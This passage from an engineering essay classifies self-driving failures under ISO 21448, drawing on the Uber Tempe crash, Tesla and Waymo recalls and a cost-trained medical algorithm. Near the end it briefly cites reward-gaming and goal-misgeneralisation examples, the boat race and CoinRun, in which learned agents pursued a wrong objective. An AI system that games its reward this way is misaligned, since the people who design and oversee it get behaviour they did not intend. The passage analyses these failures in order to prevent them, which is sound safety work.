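The earlier cases that are hardest to classify are the planner whose reward subtracts only 100 points for a crash and detector B, which found only 2 of the 20 wheelchair users. The entries in this table are interpretations of each scheme.

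| Scheme | Planner with a crash penalty that is too low | Detector that overlooks wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Specification insufficiency, if the reward is part of the specification | Either category, depending on the wording of the requirement |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety requirements if the team specified the penalty, otherwise model design | AI safety requirements, dataset or model design |
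| ISO/TS 5083, annex B | As under ISO/PAS 8800 | As under ISO/PAS 8800 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Class does not depend on the cause | Class does not depend on the cause |
| EASA's learning assurance | Error in the learning process | Poor generalisation |

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the classification of the planner's problem depends on whether the team wrote the penalty down as a requirement, but the team must change the same number in either case.

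Detector B is harder to classify. A team could blame the requirement, which did not mention wheelchair users, or the dataset, if it contained few of them. But detector A came from the same requirement, dataset and network design, and found 18 of the 20. The difference between the two detectors therefore arose by chance during training, and not in any of the three places where Skoglund and colleagues would look for a root cause.

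Skoglund and colleagues add a fourth item, the development process, when they turn from causes to remedies. This is where an engineer could act. Hawkins's team trains many candidate models, keeps those that meet the requirements, and picks the one with the best balance of missed and false detections. A team selecting a pedestrian detector this way could choose detector A over detector B only if it scored wheelchair users separately, because the two have equal overall scores.

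## Recorded crashes and recalls under the two categories

Official records of failures rarely use ISO's vocabulary. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, while the road safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes recall reports that manufacturers write themselves. Readers have to infer the category of each case by asking whether the hazard would have remained if the component had met its specification perfectly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, left the recall report's cause field blank in all five of its recalls discussed below, but its descriptions of the defects are more informative.

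### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
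|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
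| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier recorded positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

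The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

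Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car following the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph.

The test points to a specification insufficiency. The software followed its rules on braking and tracking history but still hit the woman. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that equipment already in the car could have performed much better. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list,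 PBL argues that hazard identification would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories.

The best argument for a performance insufficiency concerns the classifier. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but could still predict their path from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A classifier that had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian might have prevented the crash. Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had by then changed its sensor fusion, its use of tracking history and its treatment of jaywalking, so the rerun does not show which change was responsible for the better result. Under ISO's 2022 wording, insufficiencies of both kinds probably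 contributed.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator had looked down at the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Under ISO 21448 her inattention was indirect misuse, so weak safeguards against it also count as insufficiencies. The car had a camera facing her, but managers checked the recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. After the crash, Uber installed a system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds, so the earlier weakness looks like a missing requirement rather than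 a limit of the technology.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla gave drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software a feature that let the car roll through an all-way-stop junction, where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for rolling through. The feature had to be enabled in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, below 5.6 mph and with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to detect no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, near the junction. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

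Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, then recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled it with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The filing lists Tesla's design of the feature as the cause.

This is a specification insufficiency, because a car that met all seven conditions would still not stop. The specification was unusually complete. Tesla had considered what the car should do at these junctions and had chosen the behaviour it later recalled. ISO 26262 would not treat this as a malfunction, since the car did what its designers intended.

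The specification contributed to the hazard, even if perception did too. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues". The argument for this view is that rolling slowly through an empty junction hurts nobody, so the danger arises only when the car's perception fails and it overlooks someone. But the conditions required only that the car *detect* no pedestrian or cyclist, so a car that overlooked a cyclist could still meet them all. A complete stop would have given the car and the cyclist more time, and removing that margin made a missed detection more dangerous.

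### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur only if four things were true together:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
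2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 vehicles. The first two conditions describe weaknesses in the system. The other two describe the situation that exposed those weaknesses, so they resemble ISO's triggering conditions. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, includes a guess that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble.

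The filing does not define the damage score. The name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let the car treat a plastic bag differently from a wall. If so, the score is a proxy for what Waymo wanted, and a planner that relies on it may let the car hit a pole that has a low score. This resembles reward misspecification, but a reward shapes a planner during training, whereas the perception system produced this score while the car was driving.

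The classification depends on why the score was low. According to The Robot Report, Waymo said the update corrected an error in the software, which implies that Waymo had wanted a higher score. A perception system that produced one would have prevented the collision, so this looks like a performance insufficiency, or a systematic fault if a programmer had entered the wrong value. Alternatively, Waymo may have rated poles in general as minor obstacles, perhaps because it expected the map to keep cars away from them. Perception would then have worked as specified, and the specification would have been insufficient.

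The blog post asks how the low score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. The oversight is most troubling if the score was low for poles in general, because reviewers could have spotted that rule, whereas a wrong score for one unusual pole would have been much easier to miss.

The map is easier to classify. According to the filing, Waymo's map updates were meant to include the hard edge near poles so that the map "meets Waymo specifications" there. The requirement apparently existed and the map did not meet it, which looks like an ordinary systematic fault.

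An earlier Waymo recall raises a similar question about prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* concerns a car that made contact with a pickup truck being towed backwards in December 2023. It identifies incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the risk. The predictor's performance was insufficient if Waymo required correct predictions for all vehicles, but the specification was insufficient if the requirements did not cover vehicles under tow.

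### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to two parts of the software working together.

Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, before a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected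 systems so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way.

The test points to a specification insufficiency, although less clearly than in Tesla's case. If an ambulance really was stuck behind a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus, even a perfect predictor would have detected that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. Under the old order of priorities, the car could then have driven past the bus while children were crossing.

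The timing supports the other verdict, because the old priorities had not caused this behaviour before the August release changed the predictor. If the new predictor wrongly predicted that cars were blocking buses, a correct one would have kept the cars stationary in those encounters. The filing does not state whether the predictions were wrong. It suggests that either restoring the old predictor or changing the priorities would have removed the problem, so the new predictor and the old priorities both contributed and neither was enough alone. ISO would call this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

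Later events cast doubt on whether the filing had identified the whole problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

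NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. They may involve a different weakness, such as failing to detect the stop arm, or the new priorities may not have worked as intended. Either way, a conclusion based on the 2025 filing applies only to the mechanism Waymo described there.

### Road closures and floodwater in 2026

In a recall filed in July 2026, Waymo named possible causes that fall into both of ISO's categories. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

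On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones and entered lanes with active construction. The filing attributes the Phoenix incidents to perception, but it joins the possible causes of the Bay Area incidents with "and/or".

If Waymo required its cars to recognise closure signs, the Phoenix incidents were performance insufficiencies, because a car that met the requirement would have stayed on open roads. Arguably, they were specification insufficiencies instead, because the closures were planned and Waymo could have required up-to-date closure information in its route planning, so that cars avoided the closures even if they missed a sign. Waymo later made operational changes to identify planned zones better. The Bay Area incidents cannot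 be assigned to a single category without more information on each car. The remedy, for 3,871 systems, improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

Perception and response are easier to tell apart in a second recall, filed two months earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The defect, in 3,791 systems, was that a car on a faster road might slow for such water but not stop.

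The car's specified response seems insufficient, because the car had detected a potentially impassable flood and only slowed down. If its sensors could not determine the depth, one could call that a performance insufficiency and regard slowing down as a reasonable compromise under uncertainty. That compromise is harder to defend when the result may be a loss of control, because a car that cannot determine the depth can still stop.

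As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not improve the car's perception or its response. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

### A medical score trained on cost

The clearest case of a wrong training objective comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

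The cost of a patient's care depends on access as well as illness. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one receives $10,000 of treatment a year and the other only $6,000 because she has more trouble getting appointments. An accurate prediction of cost will rank the second patient lower, although she needs just as much help. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients with a given score were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

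ISO 21448 does not apply to hospitals, but by analogy with its test, the specification was clearly insufficient, because even a perfect predictor of cost would have overlooked many patients who needed help. Better technology would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already predicted costs well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues also showed that training on measures of health instead of cost reduced the disparity, which suggests that the data and methods could support a better target.

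The performance label fits even less well here than it did for a driving reward, since the component accurately did what its developers had trained it to do. A critic could still argue, as with the driving reward, that the requirement to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care was sound, and that using cost was a design choice that failed to meet it.

### Learned and written parts

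The hospital algorithm is the only one of these systems whose failed component is known to be learned. The official accounts of the road cases describe some parts as deliberate design decisions but do not specify whether the others were trained. Engineers commonly use trained networks for perception and prediction, but that is not evidence that a particular release used them.

| Case | Parts that people designed or wrote | Parts that may be learned |
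|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Rules on tracking history, the braking limits and the one-second delay | Object classification |
| Tesla's rolling stop | The seven conditions | Detection of cars, pedestrians and cyclists |
| Waymo's utility pole | The map specification | The damage score |
| Waymo and school buses | The feature for not blocking priority vehicles | Prediction of other road users' intentions |
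| Waymo and construction zones | Operational restrictions after the incidents | Recognition of the zones, and possibly the priorities |
| Waymo and floodwater | The approved operating conditions | Flood detection, and possibly the response |
| Hospital algorithm | The choice of cost as the target | The risk score, known to be learned |

The strongest specification verdicts in the road cases concern parts in the middle column, such as Tesla's conditions and Uber's braking limits. The official documents describe these, so an outsider can compare them with what the car did. For the parts in the right column, the documents describe what went wrong but include no training objective, dataset or acceptance threshold. The most important gap is the lack of this information for the damage score. If Waymo trained a network to produce that score, the filing is consistent with either labels that rated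 poles too low or correct labels that the network learned badly.

### A study that classified outputs instead

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) faced the same lack of information on a larger scale in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. They examined more than 2,500 disengagements, occasions when a test car leaves automated mode, from the reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles published for 2021. They also watched 32 road test videos, which covered nine brands and lasted 10 hours and 17 minutes in total. Many showed the car's internal display alongside the real scene, so the researchers could spot objects missing from the display, such as a traffic light pole.

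The paper classifies output insufficiencies and identifies 16 types. It does not sort the cases into specification and performance insufficiencies, which it describes as diverse in origin and hard to classify comprehensively. Finding root causes would also have required detailed knowledge of each car's hardware and software.

| Category | Number of types | Example | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
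| World model | 8 | Missed object | Ground truth |
| Traffic rule | 2 | Violation of right of way | Traffic rules |
| Motion plan | 3 | Unsafe planned path | Human intuition |
| Operational design domain | 3 | Wrong weather classification | Ground truth |

Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did, and most of these insufficiencies concerned the world model or the motion plan. The ratio depends on what companies chose to report, because Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where the report clearly stated one. In the videos they found 71 driving scenarios with output insufficiencies and judged 62 of them (87 per cent) to be safety-critical, meaning that the scenario could have become dangerous if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. This percentage does not estimate how often automated driving is dangerous, partly because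 some of the videos came from companies that may have selected favourable drives.

Classifying outputs avoids much of the disagreement over causes. A Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus and a Tesla that rolls through a stop sign have both violated traffic regulations, whether their priorities or their predictions were wrong. Because either cause can produce the same type of output, an engineer cannot determine from the output type whether to change a rule or improve a predictor.

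Fu and colleagues also tested whether one driving system could compensate for another's weaknesses. They ran Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot through the same simulated scenes and found 42 output insufficiencies, of which 23 were missed objects. Openpilot missed 17 of these objects, Autoware.Auto four and Apollo two. The systems were built for different conditions, and the researchers left out some comparisons that would have been unfair.

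Apollo was the most capable of the three, but in one scene it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's route, while Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier. Fu and colleagues propose Daruma, a design that would compare several systems during a drive and give control to the safest. In their experiment, the systems sometimes failed at different moments, which Daruma needs in order to work. The experiment does not measure how many crashes switching would prevent, because a fixed script drove the simulated car and the three systems ran one after another. Switching also would not help with a mistake that all the systems share, for example if none of them were required to stop for floodwater.

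### Agreement between analysts

Fu and colleagues do not report how often two people assigned the same output type to a scene. An agreement rate would be even more useful for ISO's two categories, because the same record can support either one, as the school bus filing does. Bowell and colleagues expected analysts to disagree in this way about control system incidents but did not measure the disagreement, so it is unclear how much a count of specification insufficiencies would depend on who did the counting.

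A study could have two analysts separately classify the same recall filings. Raw agreement would be misleading if one category were much more common. If each analyst called 80 per cent of cases specification insufficiencies at random, they would still agree on about 68 per cent of all cases. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Analysts with those labelling rates who agreed on 80 per cent of cases would score (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

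The study would also need to allow a verdict of "both", since analysts would otherwise have to pick one category for Waymo's construction zone filing, which Waymo itself did not do. The analysts could then repeat the classification with the companies' internal requirements and training records. If they agreed much more often, their earlier disputes would have come mainly from missing information. If not, they would probably disagree about what counts as the specification.

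## Whether the label changes the remedy, and what has been proposed instead

Classifying causes helps engineers most when different causes need different remedies. ISO 21448's two categories give less help in choosing a remedy, because the standard lists the same four kinds of remedy for both.

### ISO's four kinds of remedy

ISO lists system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse as remedies. System modification changes the equipment or software, and a functional restriction limits what the function does or where it is available. Handing over authority returns control to a driver, if there is one. In Conrad and Schildbach's design, for example, a function whose planner may not receive the information it needs hands over to the driver at automation levels 1 to 3 and puts the car into a safe state at levels 4 and 5.

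Misuse often starts when a driver misunderstands what the function can do. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) proposes that engineers test measures against misuse by identifying a likely misuse scenario, simulating it, and evaluating how well each measure prevents or mitigates the misuse.

The table applies the four remedies to the emergency braking car whose detector had to report pedestrians at 40 metres. The examples are illustrative and do not come from ISO.

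| Remedy | Ice: the 40-metre requirement is too short | Low sun: the detector manages only 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| System modification | Require 55 metres and fit a camera that achieves it | Fit a camera with a wider brightness range, or retrain the detector |
| Functional restriction | Limit speed on ice to about 42 km/h | Limit speed in low sun to about 37 km/h |
| Handing over authority | Ask the driver to take over when the road turns icy | Ask the driver to take over when glare washes out the image |
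| Addressing misuse | Warn drivers not to rely on the function on ice | Check that the driver is watching the road |

Classifying a problem as a specification or a performance insufficiency doesn't determine its remedy. In low sun, the detector reports a pedestrian at 12 metres, and the car can stop within that distance from 37 km/h on a dry road. Engineers can therefore deal with a weak detector by adding a speed limit to the specification. They can also deal with an inadequate requirement by buying a better camera.

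ISO's process also treats the two categories alike. It classes all four remedies as functional modifications, a term it defines as "alteration of a functional specification". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian braking component, describes the resulting loop. If the expected response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, or if testing shows that too much risk remains, the developers modify the function and update its requirements, even if the original problem was a weak sensor.

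In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) grouped most of their design improvements by the part to be changed, such as the camera, the radar, the maps and nine algorithms. They worked from ISO's provisional 2019 document, before ISO introduced the concept of specification insufficiencies. Their approach suggests that knowing which element to change can be enough to start looking for a fix.

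### The retraining objection

The objection to the two labels is stronger for a learned component. Suppose a team cannot agree whether the requirement or the performance was at fault when detector B found only 2 of 20 wheelchair users. Either way, the team will probably collect more images of wheelchair users, retrain the detector and test it again. Rewriting the requirement does not by itself change the detector, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

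In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) separate limitations that come from a network's "nature", such as a lack of causal reasoning, from those that come from "nurture", such as biased data, insufficient training or poor labels. This distinction seems more relevant to the choice of remedy, because engineers can often fix nurture problems with better data or training, while limitations due to nature are harder to resolve.

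Either of ISO's categories can include nurture problems. A labelling guide that omits hand-held stop boards is a specification insufficiency, and a detector that needed more training has a performance insufficiency. The border between nature and nurture is also sometimes unclear. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues note that a lack of explainability can come from poor documentation or from the statistical nature of networks.

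The word "retraining" also covers two different repairs. The detector that misses wheelchair users may need new images but can perhaps keep its loss function. The planner that loses only 100 points for a crash needs a new reward, because more training on the old one would not help. The team must recognize that the reward needs to change, whether or not it considers the reward part of the specification.

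### What the label still decides

The label can also show whether the acceptance test has to change. Detector B passed a test that required it to find 99 per cent of 10,000 pedestrians. If the team retrains it and repeats the test, the team will learn little about wheelchair users from a pass, because the detector could miss all 20 of them and still meet even a 99.8 per cent threshold. To tell whether retraining worked, the team needs a separate required detection rate for wheelchair users. If the requirement already included one, the team could keep it unchanged, though it might need to test more people.

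The two problems also differ in whether more testing against the same requirement can reveal them. Suppose one in 200 randomly chosen test scenes has a low sun, and the detector always fails in those scenes. After 600 scenes, the team has about a 95 per cent chance of having seen at least one failure. On ice with the sun behind the car, the detector still passes because it reports pedestrians at the required 40 metres. To find that problem, the team has to test the whole car on ice or question the requirement.

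The label also affects who has to act. Conrad and Schildbach treat their planner as an element developed "out of context", which means a supplier can design it for several functions and vehicle types. The supplier states its assumptions, and the carmaker must check that they hold for its car. In this study, the assumptions include accurate maps, reliable six-second predictions of other road users' movements, and no trailers or roof racks.

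Suppose a carmaker allows trailers, and one swings into the next lane during an evasive manoeuvre. The planner may have met its specification, in which case the carmaker must forbid trailers or order a planner that accounts for them. If the planner instead misses its 30-millisecond deadline while every assumption holds, the supplier must act. In other cases, it is less clear who must act. If the map is wrong, for example, the carmaker could argue that the supplier should not have assumed maps are always accurate.

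In all three respects, the useful question is whether the component failed a written requirement. A team can answer this without deciding whether a badly trained network has a limited "technical capability", but it needs records of its requirements, including those for data and training objectives.

### Checking the specified behaviour first

In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues propose a method for finding specification insufficiencies and argue that ISO 21448 lacks one. That claim goes too far, but the standard's contents list partly supports it. The clause on specification and design has a subsection on performance insufficiencies and countermeasures but no matching one on specification insufficiencies.

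The proposed method starts by writing the car's target behaviour as facts and rules. Let T be the set of target behaviours and H the set of hazardous behaviours. The first iteration examines T ∩ H, the hazardous behaviour that the specification itself calls for. If its risk is too high, engineers change the rules or, where that is not feasible, take another measure such as restricting the operational design domain. The second iteration examines H \ T, the hazardous departures from the target behaviour. To finish, the engineers must show that

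r₁ + r₂ < r₀,

where r₁ is the risk from the specified behaviour, r₂ the risk from departures, and r₀ the acceptable risk.

In the example, an automated van approaches a crosswalk in Berlin. One rule is that a pedestrian near the crosswalk intends to use it, and another is that the van must then stop. If someone crosses the road between the van and the crosswalk, too far from the crosswalk to count as near, neither rule applies, so a van that follows its specification keeps going and may hit them. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar gap.

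Salem and colleagues use invented figures for a fleet of 1,000 vans to estimate one pedestrian death at crosswalks in about 8 million hours of operation, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They estimate 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for human drivers in Berlin, so the vans would be about 270 times as dangerous. The paper gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million km, presumably a misprint for 8.623 billion. The printed figure would make the vans look safer than human drivers.

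Salem and colleagues propose that the van infer a pedestrian's intention from the traffic context instead of from position alone. The second iteration would then examine how reliably it does so.

These iterations correspond roughly to ISO's categories and usefully add an order in which to check them. If the written rules were safe, a bad training reward would appear in the second iteration, because the trained planner would depart from those rules. The method's main weakness is that it takes the catalogue of scenarios and the acceptance criteria as given. It found the gap at the crosswalk because the catalogue already included a pedestrian crossing there.

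### Patterns of error over time

*STEAM & MoSAFE*, by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, keeps ISO's categories but focuses on which errors matter. A detector may miss an obstacle in one frame without doing harm, but missing it throughout the approach may cause a crash. STEAM therefore models sequences of errors, and MoSAFE is a method for identifying the dangerous ones.

The emergency braking car illustrates the difference. At 50 km/h on a dry road it needs 19 metres to stop, so a detector that should report a pedestrian at 40 metres has 21 metres to spare. The car covers that distance in about 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames at 30 frames per second. It can still stop if the detector is one second late, but if the detector is two seconds late, the car hits the pedestrian at roughly 37 km/h.

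Engineers begin with a simple model of the driving policy and the road. They add deviations, such as an interruption in braking, to see which ones lead to harm. They then work backwards, using a more detailed model of the software, to find the errors that could produce those deviations. For a learned component, the resulting safety requirement is an upper limit on how often a dangerous pattern of errors may occur.

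Under this division, ice belongs in the first model because road friction affects whether the car can stop but not the camera image. Low sun changes the image, so it belongs in the second. This division differs from ISO's between specification and performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range chosen badly for the operating conditions as an example of a specification insufficiency, while ISO lists limited sensor range as a performance insufficiency.

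For perception, STEAM defines an error by comparison with the real scene. Planning has no such ground truth, so engineers assess a plan's quality or its distance from a desired policy. A planner trained on a bad reward would be in error by this standard even if it maximised that reward, but the standard can be applied only if someone has stated the desired policy. The method also requires detailed models of the car and its surroundings, and identifying a dangerous error pattern does not explain why the network produces it.

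### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas describe the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), which ISO 21448 lists in its bibliography. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next they look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when it should not be, or wrong in its timing, order or duration. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action.

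One common explanation is a flawed process model, in which the controller has wrong information about what it controls. Becker and colleagues applied STPA to an automated motorway function and identified a lane change into an occupied or obstructed space as one hazard. The software might order that change because its process model shows the lane as empty. Their examples of causes include system limitations, environmental factors and foreseeable misuse.

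A planner with a bad reward could have a correct process model and still act dangerously. It might detect a car in the next lane but move over anyway because the penalty for a crash is small. STPA would place this problem in the control algorithm. Analysts can also include the development team in the diagram, so that the analysis covers the decision that allowed the bad reward. For example, a manager who approves the planner because of a high benchmark score has a flawed process model of the planner.

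STPA is harder to apply to a network that turns images directly into steering, because the analyst has no separate process model to inspect. STPA's results may also need further sorting before engineers can use them under ISO 21448. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) is about using STPA to find triggering conditions. But Conrad and Schildbach observe that some of the triggering conditions in an earlier STPA study of lane keeping do not seem to fit ISO's definition.

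### Catalogues of network limitations

Some researchers start from a list of known weaknesses in neural networks. Pavlitska and colleagues use the five that Sämann and colleagues listed for automotive perception.

| Limitation | Example of the hazard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Wider training data, retraining |
| Lack of efficiency | The car receives the perception result too late to brake | Faster model |
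| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot find a hidden failure | Logging, methods for explaining outputs |
| Lack of plausibility | The car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there | Plausibility checks |
| Lack of robustness | A sticker makes the network overlook a vehicle | Training on manipulated inputs |

They rated each limitation for accidental hazards using the method in ISO 26262, and for deliberate attacks using the corresponding security standard. They acknowledge relying on their own judgement for the risk levels, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

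The catalogue connects causes to remedies more directly than ISO's two labels do, but its five limitations don't include a wrong training objective. A planner could generalise well, run quickly and resist attack while accurately pursuing a bad reward. Pavlitska and colleagues limited their study to camera perception, where a bad reward is less of a concern than in planning. Even in perception, though, a loss function can give too little weight to a dangerous kind of mistake. Another catalogue they describe, in ISO/IEC TR 5469, includes "specificability", so a catalogue can cover this problem.

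### Doubts about the safety argument

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) starts from the safety argument for a component. It analyses what causes insufficiencies in a model and examines the argument's context, evidence and inferences. Burton's earlier paper, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), built such arguments around a causal model of safety. This work treats the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour as a source of uncertainty that engineers must reduce and justify.

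Suppose a team argues that its sign detector is safe because it found 99 per cent of the signs in a test. A reviewer could doubt the context if the test roads had no roadworks, or the evidence if some labels were wrong. The reviewer could also doubt the inference, because 99 per cent may not be enough if the missed signs are the most dangerous ones to miss. The team can investigate each doubt without first deciding whether the problem is a specification or a performance insufficiency.

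*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on a related approach, Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. That approach records counterarguments, or "defeaters", which developers must answer or explicitly accept as remaining risk. To search for defeaters, Chen and colleagues divide development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and in each phase they consider six factors from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

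A reviewer could raise a wrong objective as a defeater, or objection, to the claim that a high reward means safe driving. The developers would then have to calculate, for example, how many crashes a car could have and still earn a high reward. But the reviewer has to think of the objection first. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is still difficult to measure confidence, handle defeaters and avoid confirmation bias. Even when a doubt is well documented, engineers may not know what to change.

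### Specification, robustness and assurance

*Building safe artificial intelligence* (Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) divides AI safety into specification (the system's purpose), robustness (its ability to withstand disturbances) and assurance (people's ability to monitor and control it). The ideal specification is what people want, and the revealed specification is what the system's behaviour shows. Between them is the design specification, such as a reward function, which engineers use to build the system.

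The training objective falls clearly under the design specification. In the boat race the reward was wrong, so the gap was between the ideal and the design, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right and the gap was between the design and the revealed behaviour. ISO's categories of specification and performance insufficiency separate these cases less clearly.

The three areas still overlap. An engineer could classify the CoinRun agent's failure as a lack of robustness to new conditions, because it happened after the researchers moved the coin, or as a specification problem, because the agent did something its designers did not want. The scheme was meant for AI in general and has no acceptance criteria or triggering conditions for a car. It helps engineers describe a wrong objective, but they need another method to decide how much danger that objective creates.

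### Changing the definition of safety

Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* starts with losses that current standards handle poorly. By one count, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Some cars stopped to avoid a possible crash and then blocked the way. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed anyone, but delays to emergency crews created risk.

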